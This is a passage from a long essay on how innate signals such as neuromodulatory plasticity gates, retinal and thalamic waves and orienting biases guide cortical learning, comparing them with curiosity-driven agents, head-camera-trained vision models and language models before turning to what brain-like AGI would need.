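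In one rat that had heard a 9 kHz tone, neurons at 20 of these places responded best to sounds near 9 kHz, compared with 6 in a similar map from an untreated rat. Almost half of its auditory cortex responded to the tone at the volume used in training, compared with less than a quarter normally. In one rat that had heard rapid trains of six short 9 kHz pips, over 85% of the auditory cortex responded. In two rats mapped after a week, the cortex had changed nearly half as much as in rats trained for about a month.

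Four rats also heard two other tones just as often, but never within eight seconds of the stimulation. As in the invented example of the timed gate, these tones had no measurable effect on the map.

Kilgard concludes that the nucleus basalis plays an "active instructional role". This is true in that the stimulation picked out which sounds mattered, but it was the same for every rat, and information about pitch came only from the tones. The sound also determined the kind of change. In *Plasticity of temporal information processing in the primary auditory cortex* (1998), Kilgard and Merzenich paired the stimulation with trains of tones at a fixed rate. Neurons in the primary auditory cortex usually can't follow more than about 12 tones a second. Pairing with 15 a second raised this limit, and pairing with 5 a second lowered it.

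The study has gaps. Kilgard tested whether acetylcholine was responsible by destroying the neurons that supply it. The map then showed no significant expansion, but he did this in only two rats. He also notes that only about a third of the neurons projecting from the nucleus basalis release acetylcholine. The study also had no group of rats that heard the tones for weeks without stimulation.

Later work suggests that the cortex needs acetylcholine for changes that come from learning a task, but not for every change. Ramanathan, Tuszynski and Conner (2009), in *The Basal Forebrain Cholinergic System Is Required Specifically for Behaviorally Mediated Cortical Map Plasticity*, cut the nerve that moves a rat's whiskers, which makes neighbouring parts of the motor cortex expand. Within two hours, the area controlling the neck grew from 1.0 to 1.6 square millimetres in normal rats, and from 0.9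 to 1.9 in rats that had lost nearly all of the area's acetylcholine supply. Learning to reach for food pellets also enlarges part of the motor map, but that change did require acetylcholine.

Skill may not depend on a larger area of the map, either. In 2011, Amanda Reed, Kilgard and colleagues reported that rats with an expanded region for certain tones learned to tell those tones apart sooner. But in rats that had practised for weeks, the map returned to normal and the skill remained. We would expect this if the gate mainly speeds up learning.

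### Letting signals through and letting them leave a trace

The thalamus can also stop the cortex from learning about something by not passing on signals about it. The thalamic reticular nucleus is a thin sheet of inhibitory neurons wrapped around the thalamus. Fibres running between the thalamus and the cortex pass through this sheet and branch within it. The sheet's neurons send fibres into the thalamus, where they suppress the cells that relay signals to the cortex.

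In 2015, Ralf Wimmer, Michael Halassa and colleagues trained mice to follow either a flash or a sound and ignore the other. When a mouse had to follow the flash, neurons in the visual part of the reticular nucleus fired less, and the visual relay responded more strongly. When it had to follow the sound, the opposite happened. Disturbing the prefrontal cortex disrupted this adjustment, so in a trained adult the filter depends partly on what the cortex has already learned. This filter can't explain how a newborn with an immature prefrontal cortex selects what to learn from, unless the brainstem also controls the filter.

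The pulvinar adjusts how strongly the primary visual cortex responds to what an animal sees. In 2012, Gopathy Purushothaman and colleagues silenced part of the pulvinar in small primates called bush babies, and neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex almost stopped responding to what the animal saw. When the researchers excited the pulvinar instead, the matching part of the cortex responded more strongly.

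An attention gate, a, belongs with the input in the three-factor rule:

Δw = η × g × (a × x) × y

Halving g halves the change. Halving a usually reduces the output neuron's firing too, and if y also halves, the change falls to a quarter. An experimenter who closed the attention gate would see a weaker cortical response while the animal is looking. Closing the plasticity gate can leave that response intact, but the animal retains no trace of it.

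Kilgard describes a study by Gregg Recanzone and colleagues in which two groups of monkeys received identical sounds and touches. One group had to respond to the sounds and the other to the touches. Several weeks later, the auditory map had changed only in the monkeys that attended to sounds, and the touch map only in those that attended to touches. Attention might have strengthened the relevant signals, opened a plasticity gate in the relevant part of the cortex, or both. Many experiments, including Singer's with kittens that neglected one side of space, can't distinguish these possibilities because they measure the cortex only afterwards.

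### Waves that cross the retina

Gates are useful only if the brain has something to learn from, and a developing brain generates some of its own training data. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* (2025) divides the waves of activity in a mouse's retina into three stages. From a few days before birth, the waves are diffuse and variable. For roughly the first ten days after birth, slow waves cross large parts of the retina about once a minute, as cells called starburst amacrine cells excite each other with acetylcholine. Faster waves, driven by a different chemical, then continue until shortly before the mouse can see.

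Williams explains in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* that retinal waves sweep across the retina at random from birth until shortly before the eyes open. In 2021, Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported that the waves then develop a preferred direction, which matches optic flow, the way a scene streams across the retina when an animal moves forward. When the researchers disturbed the flow of the waves by interfering with starburst cells, neurons in the superior colliculus were worse at detecting the direction of movement once the mice opened their eyes.

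The waves therefore resemble something in the world before the mouse has seen it, so they seem to carry content. But the retina's own motion detectors also depend on starburst cells, so the colliculus may have been impaired because the retina sent it poorer signals. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity maps* (2022) reports that mice without the earlier, acetylcholine-driven waves lost nearly all of the retina's selectivity for horizontal movement, even though their later waves flowed in the normal direction. The directional waves were not enough to produce this selectivity, and the researchers could not determine how the earlier waves contribute to it.

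Most of this evidence concerns the colliculus, not the cortex. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* describes recordings in living mice in which each retinal wave produced a matching wave in the colliculus. *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus* (Teh, Sibille and colleagues, 2023) presents a computer model in which waves with a preferred direction helped produce the colliculus's map of edge orientations. Activity may therefore partly tune even a supposedly innate detector below the cortex. This blurs Byrnes's distinction between the Learning and Steering Subsystems, although he accepts that experience can adjust innate circuits.

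Retinal waves probably matter to the visual cortex too, but researchers know less about how. Miller (1999) pointed out that monkeys are born with cortical neurons selective for the orientation of edges. If activity instructs this selectivity, that activity must arise without vision. A later review, *Glutamatergic Retinal Waves*, cautioned that nobody had clearly shown that the late waves travel through the visual system, or had changed their pattern in a living animal without also changing the amount of activity.

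Models show at least that retinal waves contain enough information to learn useful visual features from. Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, applied an algorithm that extracts slowly changing features to simulated waves. It produced units that resembled complex cells, a common type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. *ReWaRD* (2023) describes image-recognition networks that were pre-trained on simulated waves before being trained on any pictures, which helped them about as much as a leading pre-training method. A program that generates moving blobs can therefore provide useful training, even if its programmer knows almost nothing about what the network will later be shown.

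### A map that forms before birth

The best evidence that the cortex itself needs such activity comes from research on touch. Each large whisker on a mouse's snout has its own column of cortex, and neighbouring whiskers have neighbouring columns. Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues showed in 2019 that a rough version of this map already exists in the embryo, while waves of activity are crossing the thalamus. They also engineered mice whose thalamic neurons produced extra potassium channels, which made the neurons less likely to fire. The thalamic waves disappeared, the cortex became overexcitable and the columns did not form.

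This is consistent with *Development of Cortical Sensory Maps* (Kaas, 1988), which concluded that crude maps can form without instructions from the senses. The activity in the embryo came from the thalamus, not the whiskers, so a map can depend on activity without depending on sensory experience.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the thalamic waves are instructive or permissive, because the extra channels may have changed the amount of activity as well as its pattern. Even if the pattern matters, it may only need to make neighbouring neurons fire together, so an orderly map could form from a signal that carries very little information.

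### Training a model cortex on three dots

A brain could in principle generate patterns more specific than waves. In 2003, James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen used a computer model to test whether patterns from the brainstem could explain why newborns look at faces. They were inspired by PGO waves, which are bursts of activity that start in the brainstem during dreaming sleep and spread through the thalamus to the visual cortex. Fetuses and newborns spend much of their time in a similar kind of sleep.

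1. The model contained a retina, a relay, a primary visual cortex and a higher visual area. The connections that learning would later adjust did not yet favour any kind of picture.
2. Simple blobs of activity trained the model's primary visual cortex until its neurons responded to edges of particular orientations.
3. A pattern generator then presented triangles of three dots, roughly like two eyes and a mouth. The higher area learned from them by a form of Hebb's rule.
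4. Bednar and Miikkulainen tested the "newborn" network on drawings from the infant experiments and on photographs. It responded more to faces than to most other patterns, as babies do.
5. In related simulations, the same higher area went on to learn from real faces.

This model is an alternative to the two-process theory, because one cortical area both produces the newborn's preference and learns what real faces look like. It would help explain how babies learn to recognise their mother within hours. It also solves the problem that the genome can't encode in advance which cortical neurons will respond to what, because the brainstem only has to send the pattern and the cortex forms its own connections to it.

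However, Bednar and Miikkulainen put the triangle into the model themselves. Researchers have recorded PGO waves in sleeping animals, but no one has shown that the waves contain a face-like pattern. The model shows that a learning cortex could acquire the preference this way, but it doesn't show that babies' brains do.

The model learned its preference, but the preference is innate in the sense that no face was involved in creating it. By Byrnes's definition, the model cortex learned from scratch, and the pattern generator contained the innate information. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* takes a similar view of spontaneous activity in general.

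A good reason for development to work this way is that specifying a generator and a learning rule takes far less genetic information than specifying the resulting circuit. Von der Malsburg and Singer point out that the cerebral cortex has around 10¹⁴ connections, far too many for the genes to specify individually. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, which is less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per connection. A triangle of dots, by contrast, takes only about seven numbers, two for the position of each dot and one for their shared size.

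### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

If the cortex learns heavily from its input, auditory cortex that received signals from the eyes should come to resemble visual cortex. Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested this in ferrets, which are born at a very early stage of development. In newborn ferrets, the researchers cut the fibres that carry auditory signals to the auditory part of the thalamus and removed some of the places where fibres from the retina normally end. Retinal fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex.

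When the animals grew up, many neurons in their auditory cortex responded to edges of particular orientations. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported that these neurons formed pinwheel-shaped maps similar to those in visual cortex. That year, Laurie von Melchner and colleagues tested ferrets with one rewired hemisphere. The ferrets learned to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when their normal hemisphere detected a light. When a light later appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, they went to the spout for lights, so they seemed to experience the signal as sight.

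The input only partly determined how the cortex developed. The orientation maps were less orderly than in normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less detail. Fibres from the auditory thalamus still spread across the cortex in bands that suit a map of pitch better than a map of visual space. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) casts doubt on strong claims about the brain's capacity to reorganise, and the ferrets are only a partial exception because the surgery took place before the auditory cortex had taken on its normal role.

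The experiment also left most innate signals in place. Ferrets open their eyes about a month after birth, so the retina had time to send waves of spontaneous activity to the auditory cortex before it sent any images. The cortex also still received acetylcholine and noradrenaline. The experiment is therefore good evidence that much of the difference between visual and auditory cortex comes from the input, but it doesn't show that a cortex could learn without the signals that permit change.

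### Which signals an engineer could replace with a few settings

The gate in the kitten experiments would be easy to replace. Nothing in those results requires it to respond to particular sights, and either of two chemicals is enough, so an engineer could probably get the same effect by adjusting the learning rate. Mikaitis, Pineda García and colleagues (2018), in *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System*, already added such a rule to a computer designed to simulate large networks of neurons. Scaling the learning rate by a single number may be too simple, though, because *Meta-SpikePropamine* (2023) mentions recent evidence that these chemicals affect connections in more complex ways than gating.

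The rats' gate had to open at particular moments, so an engineer would also need a rule for when to open it. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) discusses gates that respond to novelty or reward. A learner can detect novelty from its own failed predictions, without innate knowledge of faces, food or danger. But if the gate opens for a smile, the innate knowledge is in the circuit that detects smiles, and copying the chemical's effect on connections would not reproduce that knowledge.

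Retinal and thalamic waves carry a little content, such as that neighbouring points tend to be active together, or that a scene usually streams past in one direction. An engineer could build the first fact into a network's wiring, and ordinary video contains both. The three-dot triangle is more specific but just as easy to supply. It would be harder to find out whether the brainstem generates such patterns, and how many. Several hundred patterns, each for something that mattered to our ancestors, would amount to a good deal of innate knowledge, even if each one took only a few numbers to describe.

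## Artificial learners with and without innate guidance

A lesion in an animal usually disturbs more than the signal it removes, but in a simulation a programmer can delete the signal and leave the learner, its data and the test unchanged. This makes the comparison much cleaner, although a result about a program may not hold for a brain. The most detailed example of such a simulation concerns hands rather than faces.

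### A program that learned to find hands

Babies start to notice hands and watch what they do within months of birth. This is surprising, because hands are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out from their surroundings. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) tried to find out how little a learner needs built in to discover hands without anyone pointing them out.

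Their answer was a detector for what they called mover events, in which something moves into a place and leaves it changed. A hand that picks up a cup causes a mover event, but a person who walks past the table does not. The detector has no information about hands, or even about objects. It divides the video into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and reports a mover event when four things happen in one square:

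1. The square stays the same for at least two seconds.
2. Movement enters it and flows out again within a second.
3. The square stays the same for at least another two seconds.
4. It now looks different from how it looked at the start.

The researchers used about 65 minutes of black-and-white video, shot with a fixed camera, of people walking about, moving their hands and handling objects. The program cut out the area around each mover event and followed it for two seconds. It then trained a standard classifier with 2,500 of these images as positive examples and 2,500 images of nearby areas as negative examples.

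About 65% of the areas that the detector picked out contained hands. The classifier could learn from these examples even though more than a third were wrong, presumably because hands look more like each other than the mistakes do. When the classifier identified something as a hand, it was right 97% of the time, but it found only 2% of the hands in the video, mostly hands that were grasping something.

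The program improved by training itself on its own most confident detections. It followed each detected hand for up to two seconds, during which the hand often changed shape and so provided new examples. It also learned how chains of body parts lead from a face to a hand. It could then use an arm in a familiar position to find a hand with an unfamiliar shape and learn that shape, or use a familiar-looking hand to learn a new arm position. After three rounds, the program was nearly as good as one that had learned from hands labelled by people.

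The researchers also tested other cues that might have directed the program to hands. Each cue selected 2,500 areas from video of people walking around and sometimes moving things on a table.

| Cue | Selected areas that contained hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Movement of any kind | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Areas that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Areas likely to contain an object | 0.2% |

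The last three are general methods, and none of them gave the classifier enough examples of hands to learn from. Film of a person's own hands, taken from near the person's head, was not a good substitute either. A classifier trained on it was right only about 15% of the time when it identified other people's freely moving hands, compared with 97% for the one trained on mover events.

A mover event is a teaching signal because it labels part of the picture as an example of something worth learning. In this experiment, the learner needed roughly this kind of signal to acquire one skill. But the general methods dated from 2012 or earlier and had very little video. The conditions also suited the detector. With a camera on a baby's head, the whole picture would have shifted whenever the baby moved, and few squares would have stayed the same for two seconds.

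Ullman and colleagues leave open whether babies are born with a mover detector or acquire one early. They suggest raising monkeys where they will often see a mechanical device move objects. If mover events teach the brain about hands, parts of the cortex that normally respond to hands might come to respond to the device.

### Using hands to learn where people look

People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so a mover event also gives a clue to where someone is looking. At the start of each event, the program stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. To judge where a new person was looking, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. When the researchers trained it on seven people and tested it on an eighth, it was nearly as accurate as two human observers who saw the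 same face pictures.

Babies begin to follow other people's gaze at about three to six months, which helps them communicate and learn language. The program shows how a simple innate cue could lead to such a skill in two steps, first by using movement to learn to recognize hands, and then by using hands to learn to follow gaze.

However, the researchers gave the program an existing face detector instead of making it learn to detect faces, on the grounds that babies can detect faces before they learn to follow gaze. The program ignored any event for which the detector found no face, and it also started from the face when it searched for hands by way of other body parts. The simulation therefore had two built-in sources of help, and one of them, face detection, is the ability that Conspec is supposed to explain.

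### Whether newer vision models need the cue

Many current vision models are self-supervised, meaning they learn without labels by predicting missing parts of their input. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained one on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 young children. The model received one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame.

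The researchers then tested whether the model could predict what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or pulls something. It was right almost every time in most categories. Some of its attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a picture influence a prediction, consistently tracked the hand while the model predicted the object's movement. A hand's movement is often the best clue to what an object will do next, so tracking hands would help a model that has to predict everything. The model may have learned on its own something like the relationship that Ullman and colleagues built into theirs.

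The researchers gave the model the hand's new position as part of the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would discover hands unprompted. The children's video also made hands easier to learn about. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) explains that a camera worn on the body follows the wearer's attention, so hands and the things they hold tend to appear near the centre of the picture. It also describes hands as the hardest thing in the picture to interpret, because they are small, move fast, and often hide each other.

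Models that specialise in hands get more direct help. *V-JEPA Hand* (2026) presents a program that reconstructs the movements of both hands from first-person video. General training on video improved its performance, and so did training on video with automatically estimated hand positions. The program therefore had a teaching signal for hands, even if no person supplied each label.

Self-supervised models can probably learn much more about hands than the general methods of 2012 could. The best test would be to train one on Ullman and colleagues' videos without mover events and look for components that respond specifically to hands. But even if the model had such components, it would also have learned about tables, sleeves and shadows, and nothing would mark hands as more important.

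Aw and colleagues' model also needs procedures for extracting useful answers from what it has learned. For example, to find an object's outline, the researchers make the model predict what would happen if one small patch of the object moved, then check what else moves with it in the prediction. They regard these procedures, together with the architecture and the learning method, as a small innate scaffold, and suggest that the procedures might correspond to hard-wired circuits in the brain. Their model is therefore evidence against extensive innate knowledge of objects, but not against innate circuits that use learned knowledge.

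### Innate cost functions

In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) developed the idea behind the hand detector into a general proposal about the brain. A cost function measures how badly a learner is doing, and the learner changes its connections to reduce it. Marblestone and colleagues propose that the brain has many cost functions, which differ between areas and change during development, and that innate circuits generate some of them.

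For hands, a suitable cost function could be

C = −y log f(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − f(x))

where x is part of a picture, f(x) is the probability the learner gives that it contains a hand, and y is 1 if a mover event has just happened there and 0 if not. If there has been a mover event, the cost is about 0.1 when the learner's estimate is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. The innate circuit only has to supply y. Everything the learner knows about the appearance of hands is in f, which it has to learn.

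Marblestone and colleagues call these "bootstrap cost functions". They suggest that a crude rule, such as looking for two dots above a line, could first train an area to detect faces. Signals related to social reward could later train the same area to distinguish expressions. Similarly, a duckling first learns what its parent looks like and can then use this knowledge to set goals that help it learn other skills, such as finding food.

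Marblestone and colleagues argue that the cortex can learn to find hands that an innate detector misses, because it can use different cues. A mover detector misses a hand lying still on a table, but a classifier that has learned what hands look like can find it. This is their reply to the objection that a good detector would leave the cortex little to learn and a poor one would teach it mistakes. Once the brain has several ways to find hands, each can correct and extend the others, as happened in Ullman and colleagues' program.

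The proposal leaves open how the brain would use such a detector. It might treat the detector's output as a reward, train a classifier on it directly, or steer more hands and faces into view. The last option, which is Conspec's role in the two-process theory, would need no special cost function.

Marblestone and colleagues also make two different claims about the need for bootstrap cost functions. They say that these functions reduce the amount of data that learning requires, and that a learner with neither these functions nor labels would miss some important features altogether. Ullman and colleagues' results don't show which claim is right, because the general methods might have learned more from a thousand times as much video, and this wasn't tested.

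An innate cost function also need not come from below the cortex. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that the retina or an early visual area that processes movement could detect mover events. The main evidence for their proposal is that such signals work in computer programs, and nobody has yet identified a mover detector in a baby's brain.

### Curious agents in a chick's chamber

A learner might not need any signal about hands or faces if it had a general tendency to explore. Programmers often provide this with a curiosity reward, which is larger when something is harder to predict. A simple version is

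reward = (what the agent observes − what it predicted)²

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, gave rewards of this general kind to simulated animals and compared them with real chicks. The chicks had spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one rocking back and forth on a screen. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and raised 312 artificial agents in it. Each agent had a simple visual network and could move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay still. It received one of three types of curiosity reward, and had no face template and no reward for approaching the object.

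When the choice was between the familiar object and a blank screen, all the chicks had imprinted, and they spent an average of 88% of their time near the object. Only 37% of the agents had imprinted, and the average for all agents was 59%, where 50% is chance. Agents whose curiosity was rewarded for failing to predict the results of their own actions averaged 67%, while those whose curiosity was rewarded for finding views unlike earlier ones averaged 50%.

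The agents did even worse when they had to recognise the object from new angles. About 87% of the chicks could do this, but only 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred an unfamiliar object shown from the familiar angle, which looked more like what they had seen before.

These results do not isolate the effect of an innate bias, because Pak and colleagues did not raise a matching group of agents with an innate attraction to moving objects. The agents also lacked a chick's imprinting mechanism, which makes the chick return to what is familiar, whereas a curiosity reward favours what is new. The agents probably approached the object because little else changed in a white room.

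Agents with the same design, in the same room, learned to behave very differently from one another, but the chicks all ended up behaving similarly. Innate guidance may therefore matter partly because it makes the result of learning reliable. Wood and colleagues suggest that training before birth could give artificial learners a similarly robust start.

### Looking straight at the object is not enough

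Pak and colleagues suspected that the agents' vision was not the main problem, because similar visual networks had learned to recognise objects from simulated views of the chambers. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, the same laboratory studied vision separately from the decision about where to go. An agent records what it sees as it moves through a simulated chamber, and a separate network learns from the recording.

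Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, used this method to study how networks come to group objects by shape. They trained transformers, which are networks with few built-in assumptions about pictures, on 80,000 views of a chamber containing one object. The networks learned to give similar representations to views that came close together in time. Before training, they grouped new objects by colour, but afterwards all but the smallest grouped them by shape.

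The researchers then shuffled the order of the views, which prevented the networks from learning about shape. The networks learned only partly when the agent kept its head still and stared directly at the object. They learned better when it turned its head in many directions.

This complicates the idea that innate guidance helps by raising the share of useful views. In the formula for learning time, every view of the object is equally useful, even if it resembles the one before, but these networks needed varied views. A baby that only stared at faces from one angle might learn less than one that also looked around. However, the chamber held only one object, so an agent that looked around at random still saw it often, which might not happen in a cluttered room.

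Pandey and colleagues conclude that a general learner can acquire shape perception from experience. However, their transformers did so only when the researchers altered the colours of some pictures, turned some grey, or passed them all through a filter that kept colour only near the centre, roughly as the human retina does. Convolutional networks, which have more spatial structure built in, learned about shape in nearly every chamber, including those with few different views. The structure of the eye or the network can therefore replace some of the variety that a learner would otherwise need.

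Background clutter is a harder problem. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* describes chicks that saw one object against one background and then had to recognise it against different backgrounds. None of the artificial agents raised in the same conditions could do it.

### Fish that learn to stay together

Curiosity works better when the interesting things in the environment are other animals. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) raised groups of artificial fish in simulated tanks. The fish had curiosity rewards but no rule for approaching each other. They moved at random at first, then gradually learned to swim in groups, as young zebrafish do. All four types of curiosity reward the researchers tried produced this behaviour.

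The fish also learned to prefer their own kind, later staying near fish of the colour they were raised with, whether orange or blue. Most spent almost all their time with the familiar colour, compared with about 62% in the study of real zebrafish. The preference was weaker when the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength, and fish raised alone showed little or no preference.

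McGraw and colleagues suggest that the other fish were the least predictable things in the tank, so each fish learned through curiosity to keep them in view. They argue that evolution therefore did not need to provide an innate mechanism specifically for social behaviour. *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning* similarly reports that curious agents that grew up together imprinted spontaneously.

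This is good evidence that social behaviour can develop from curiosity without an innate attraction to other animals, though it doesn't show that real fish lack that attraction. The simulation also depends on another form of innate help, because the researchers stopped all learning before they tested which colour the fish preferred. If the fish had kept learning, a reward for novelty might eventually have drawn them to the unfamiliar group. McGraw and colleagues accept that their explanation requires a critical period, after which what the fish have learned stays fixed.

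### When curiosity gets stuck on noise

If curiosity attracts a learner to other animals because they are unpredictable, it should also attract the learner to anything else unpredictable, even if there is nothing to learn from it. Suppose an agent can look at a new toy or at a screen that turns black or white at random, and its reward for each look is its squared prediction error. For the toy, this error starts at 1 and halves with each look, giving rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. For the screen, if black counts as 0 and white as 1, the best prediction is always 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. After three looks at the toy, the screen gives the bigger reward, and the agent has no reason to look away from it.

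An agent rewarded for encountering things it can't predict can be distracted by random noise, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. Curious agents took much longer to learn to reach the goal, although some eventually did. A baby lying under a tree might have a similar problem, since the exact movement of the leaves is as hard to predict as anything its mother does.

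One solution would be an innate pull towards faces, which would give the baby a reason to look away from the leaves. A programmer can also use a more general solution, such as rewarding the agent for how much its predictions improve instead of how wrong they are. In the example, the toy would then give rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, while the screen would give none, because predictions about it never improve. Improvement is harder to measure in practice, but rewarding it requires no information about faces.

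Simple curiosity can still work in a noisy environment. McGraw and colleagues also raised their fish in a more realistic ocean, with drifting particles and shifting patterns of light, and the fish still formed groups. The noise problem therefore shows that a reward for surprise can be a poor guide to what is worth learning, but it is only weak evidence that a learner needs guidance toward particular things, such as faces.

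### Video from a child's point of view

Some researchers have trained networks on recordings of what a child saw, so the networks don't have to choose where to look. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported training networks on about 200 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. Averaged across tests, the best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video and speech from one child to train a network to match words to pictures. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

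Aw and colleagues' more recent model performed about as well on most tasks when trained on 132 hours of video from a single child as when trained on video from all 34 children. The full version was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away, and it picked out objects about as well as some programs trained on labelled examples.

None of these networks had an innate preference for faces, voices or hands. But the children who wore the cameras presumably did, and the cameras turned with their heads. Their parents also held things up and named things the children were already looking at. The networks therefore learned from data that a child's orienting, and an adult's response to it, had already selected. These results show that a learner doesn't need to orient for itself if it receives data selected in this way.

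One way to estimate the value of orienting is to compare networks trained with more and less of it. In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) used over 3,600 hours of video from cameras on adults' heads to train one network on the full picture and another on the area around the point where the wearer was looking. The second network was better at distinguishing similar things, such as car models or pet breeds, with an average accuracy of 37.9% compared with 33.8%. Its advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where it scored 50.6% compared with 49.0%, and it did slightly worse on some easy tests.

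These gains are modest, but they include only what eye movements add after the head has turned. The study had eye-tracking data for only 45 hours of the video and used a program to predict where people were looking in the rest. To measure the full value of orienting, researchers could put two cameras on the same child, one that follows the child's head and one that turns at random, and train the same network on each recording.

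Photographers' selection of what to photograph seems to help more. Schaumlöffel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tenth of ImageNet was better training data than 200 hours of head-camera video. But the comparison is unfair, because ImageNet contains far more kinds of things than a child sees at home.

How carefully a network's training data must be chosen also depends on how the network learns. Aw and colleagues measured how closely networks' responses to pictures matched those of higher visual areas in the brain. Training on the children's video instead of the usual data reduced the match by about 10% for an established self-supervised model, but by only about 2% for their own model. Some of the apparent need for carefully chosen data may therefore come from learning methods that are worse than the cortex's.

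### What language models show

Large language models are the strongest counterexample to the idea that a capable learner needs innate orienting. They start with random connection strengths and learn mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. They have no brainstem, reflexes or early attraction to faces or voices. Yet current models can write working software, explain most academic subjects and solve mathematics problems that few people can. Aw and colleagues note that language models can do many tasks they were not specifically trained for, but that this ability emerges only with extremely large amounts of data.

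On the most straightforward reading, a general learning method and enough data suffice for high general ability. This counts heavily against the claim that no learner could become capable without innate orienting. It is weaker evidence about children, who learn from far less data. A child might hear 100 million words by its early teens, while developers train the largest models on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. In the formula for learning time, the model has a very high rate of views and no deadline, so it could do without a signal that a child needs.

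On the other reading, language models do depend on innate guidance but receive it second-hand, as networks trained on people's photographs do. People wrote almost all of the original text, and they wrote about what they noticed and cared about, so very little of it describes the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Developers then remove much of the repetitive or meaningless material, and Aw and colleagues describe the resulting data as highly curated. Later, people write example answers or rate the model's own answers, and developers use these examples and ratings to train the model further. This stage supplies something like a teaching signal and strongly affects how the model behaves.

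The second reading is right about where the data come from, but it is easy to exaggerate how much they help. During the main part of training, no signal marks some sentences as more important than others, and the model has to predict a shopping list in the same way as a proof. The text provides selected data, which is only one way an innate signal could help. Children also benefit from other people's selection, because the adults around them point, name things and tell stories. If such guidance from other people is enough for a language model, it might also make some of a child's own innate signals less important.

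Language models learn from text, but the first people who talked had no text to learn from, so we can't learn from these models how those people came to pay attention to each other. A more relevant test would be to train a large model on data that nobody had selected, such as years of sound and video from sensors in random places. If it learned to predict the weather and the movement of water but learned very little about animals or people, that would suggest that the selection in human data matters a great deal. If it learned about all of these equally well, that view would be much harder to defend.

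## Would building a brain-like AGI require knowledge of innate circuits?

Language models learn without reflexes or an early interest in faces, but they do not learn the way a brain does. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with at least a person's range of abilities, to come from copying the brain's own learning method. Someone who copied the cortex successfully would start with a program that could do almost nothing, and would have to decide what to connect to it. One argument says that they could not get far without understanding the innate circuits that normally guide a cortex:

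1. Innate signals guide cortical learning in animals.
2. Without these signals, the cortex would not become generally capable.
3. An engineered copy of the cortex would need signals with the same function.
4. Engineers cannot supply those signals without detailed knowledge of the circuits that produce them.

Therefore, anyone who wants to turn a cortical algorithm into a capable machine needs substantial knowledge of innate circuits.

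The conclusion follows if the premises are true and words such as "signal" and "function" keep the same meaning throughout. But each premise is easy to accept if read loosely.

### Premises 1 and 2: what the animal evidence supports

Premise 1 is well supported if "innate signals" covers everything that development supplies without experience. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns within their first hour, chicks imprint more strongly on things that move like animals, and stimulating a rat's basal forebrain at the right moments determines which tones reshape its auditory cortex. The premise is less certain if the signals must come from below the cortex, because the colliculus in adult monkeys seems to get its information about faces through the visual cortex.

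No one has tested premise 2 directly, because no experiment has removed every innate signal and left a healthy cortex behind. The evidence from losing only some of the signals is mixed. The visual cortex of kittens adapted poorly after researchers damaged its supplies of both noradrenaline and acetylcholine, so a cortex with no permissive signals would probably learn very little. But people born blind become capable without any visual pull towards faces. The premise is therefore plausible for the whole set of signals but false for at least one of them, and an engineer would want to know which ones the cortex needs.

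Another reason to accept premise 2 comes from AI. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes says that MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games by planning ahead, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. A program like this needs some reward before it will do anything in particular. But the reward doesn't have to resemble anything in an animal, and a cortex might still learn to predict what it sees without any reward. Like the cortex with the perfect curator, it might then know a great deal but have no reason to act on it.

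Innate help can also come from the learner's design. A reader of *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* objected that learning from scratch might be computationally impossible without strong built-in assumptions about the world. Byrnes replied that convolutional networks have such assumptions built in, yet they learn from scratch and run on his laptop. The reader agreed that a program could probably do without whatever evolution put into the cortex, although it might take longer to learn.

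### Premise 3: the same function from a different source

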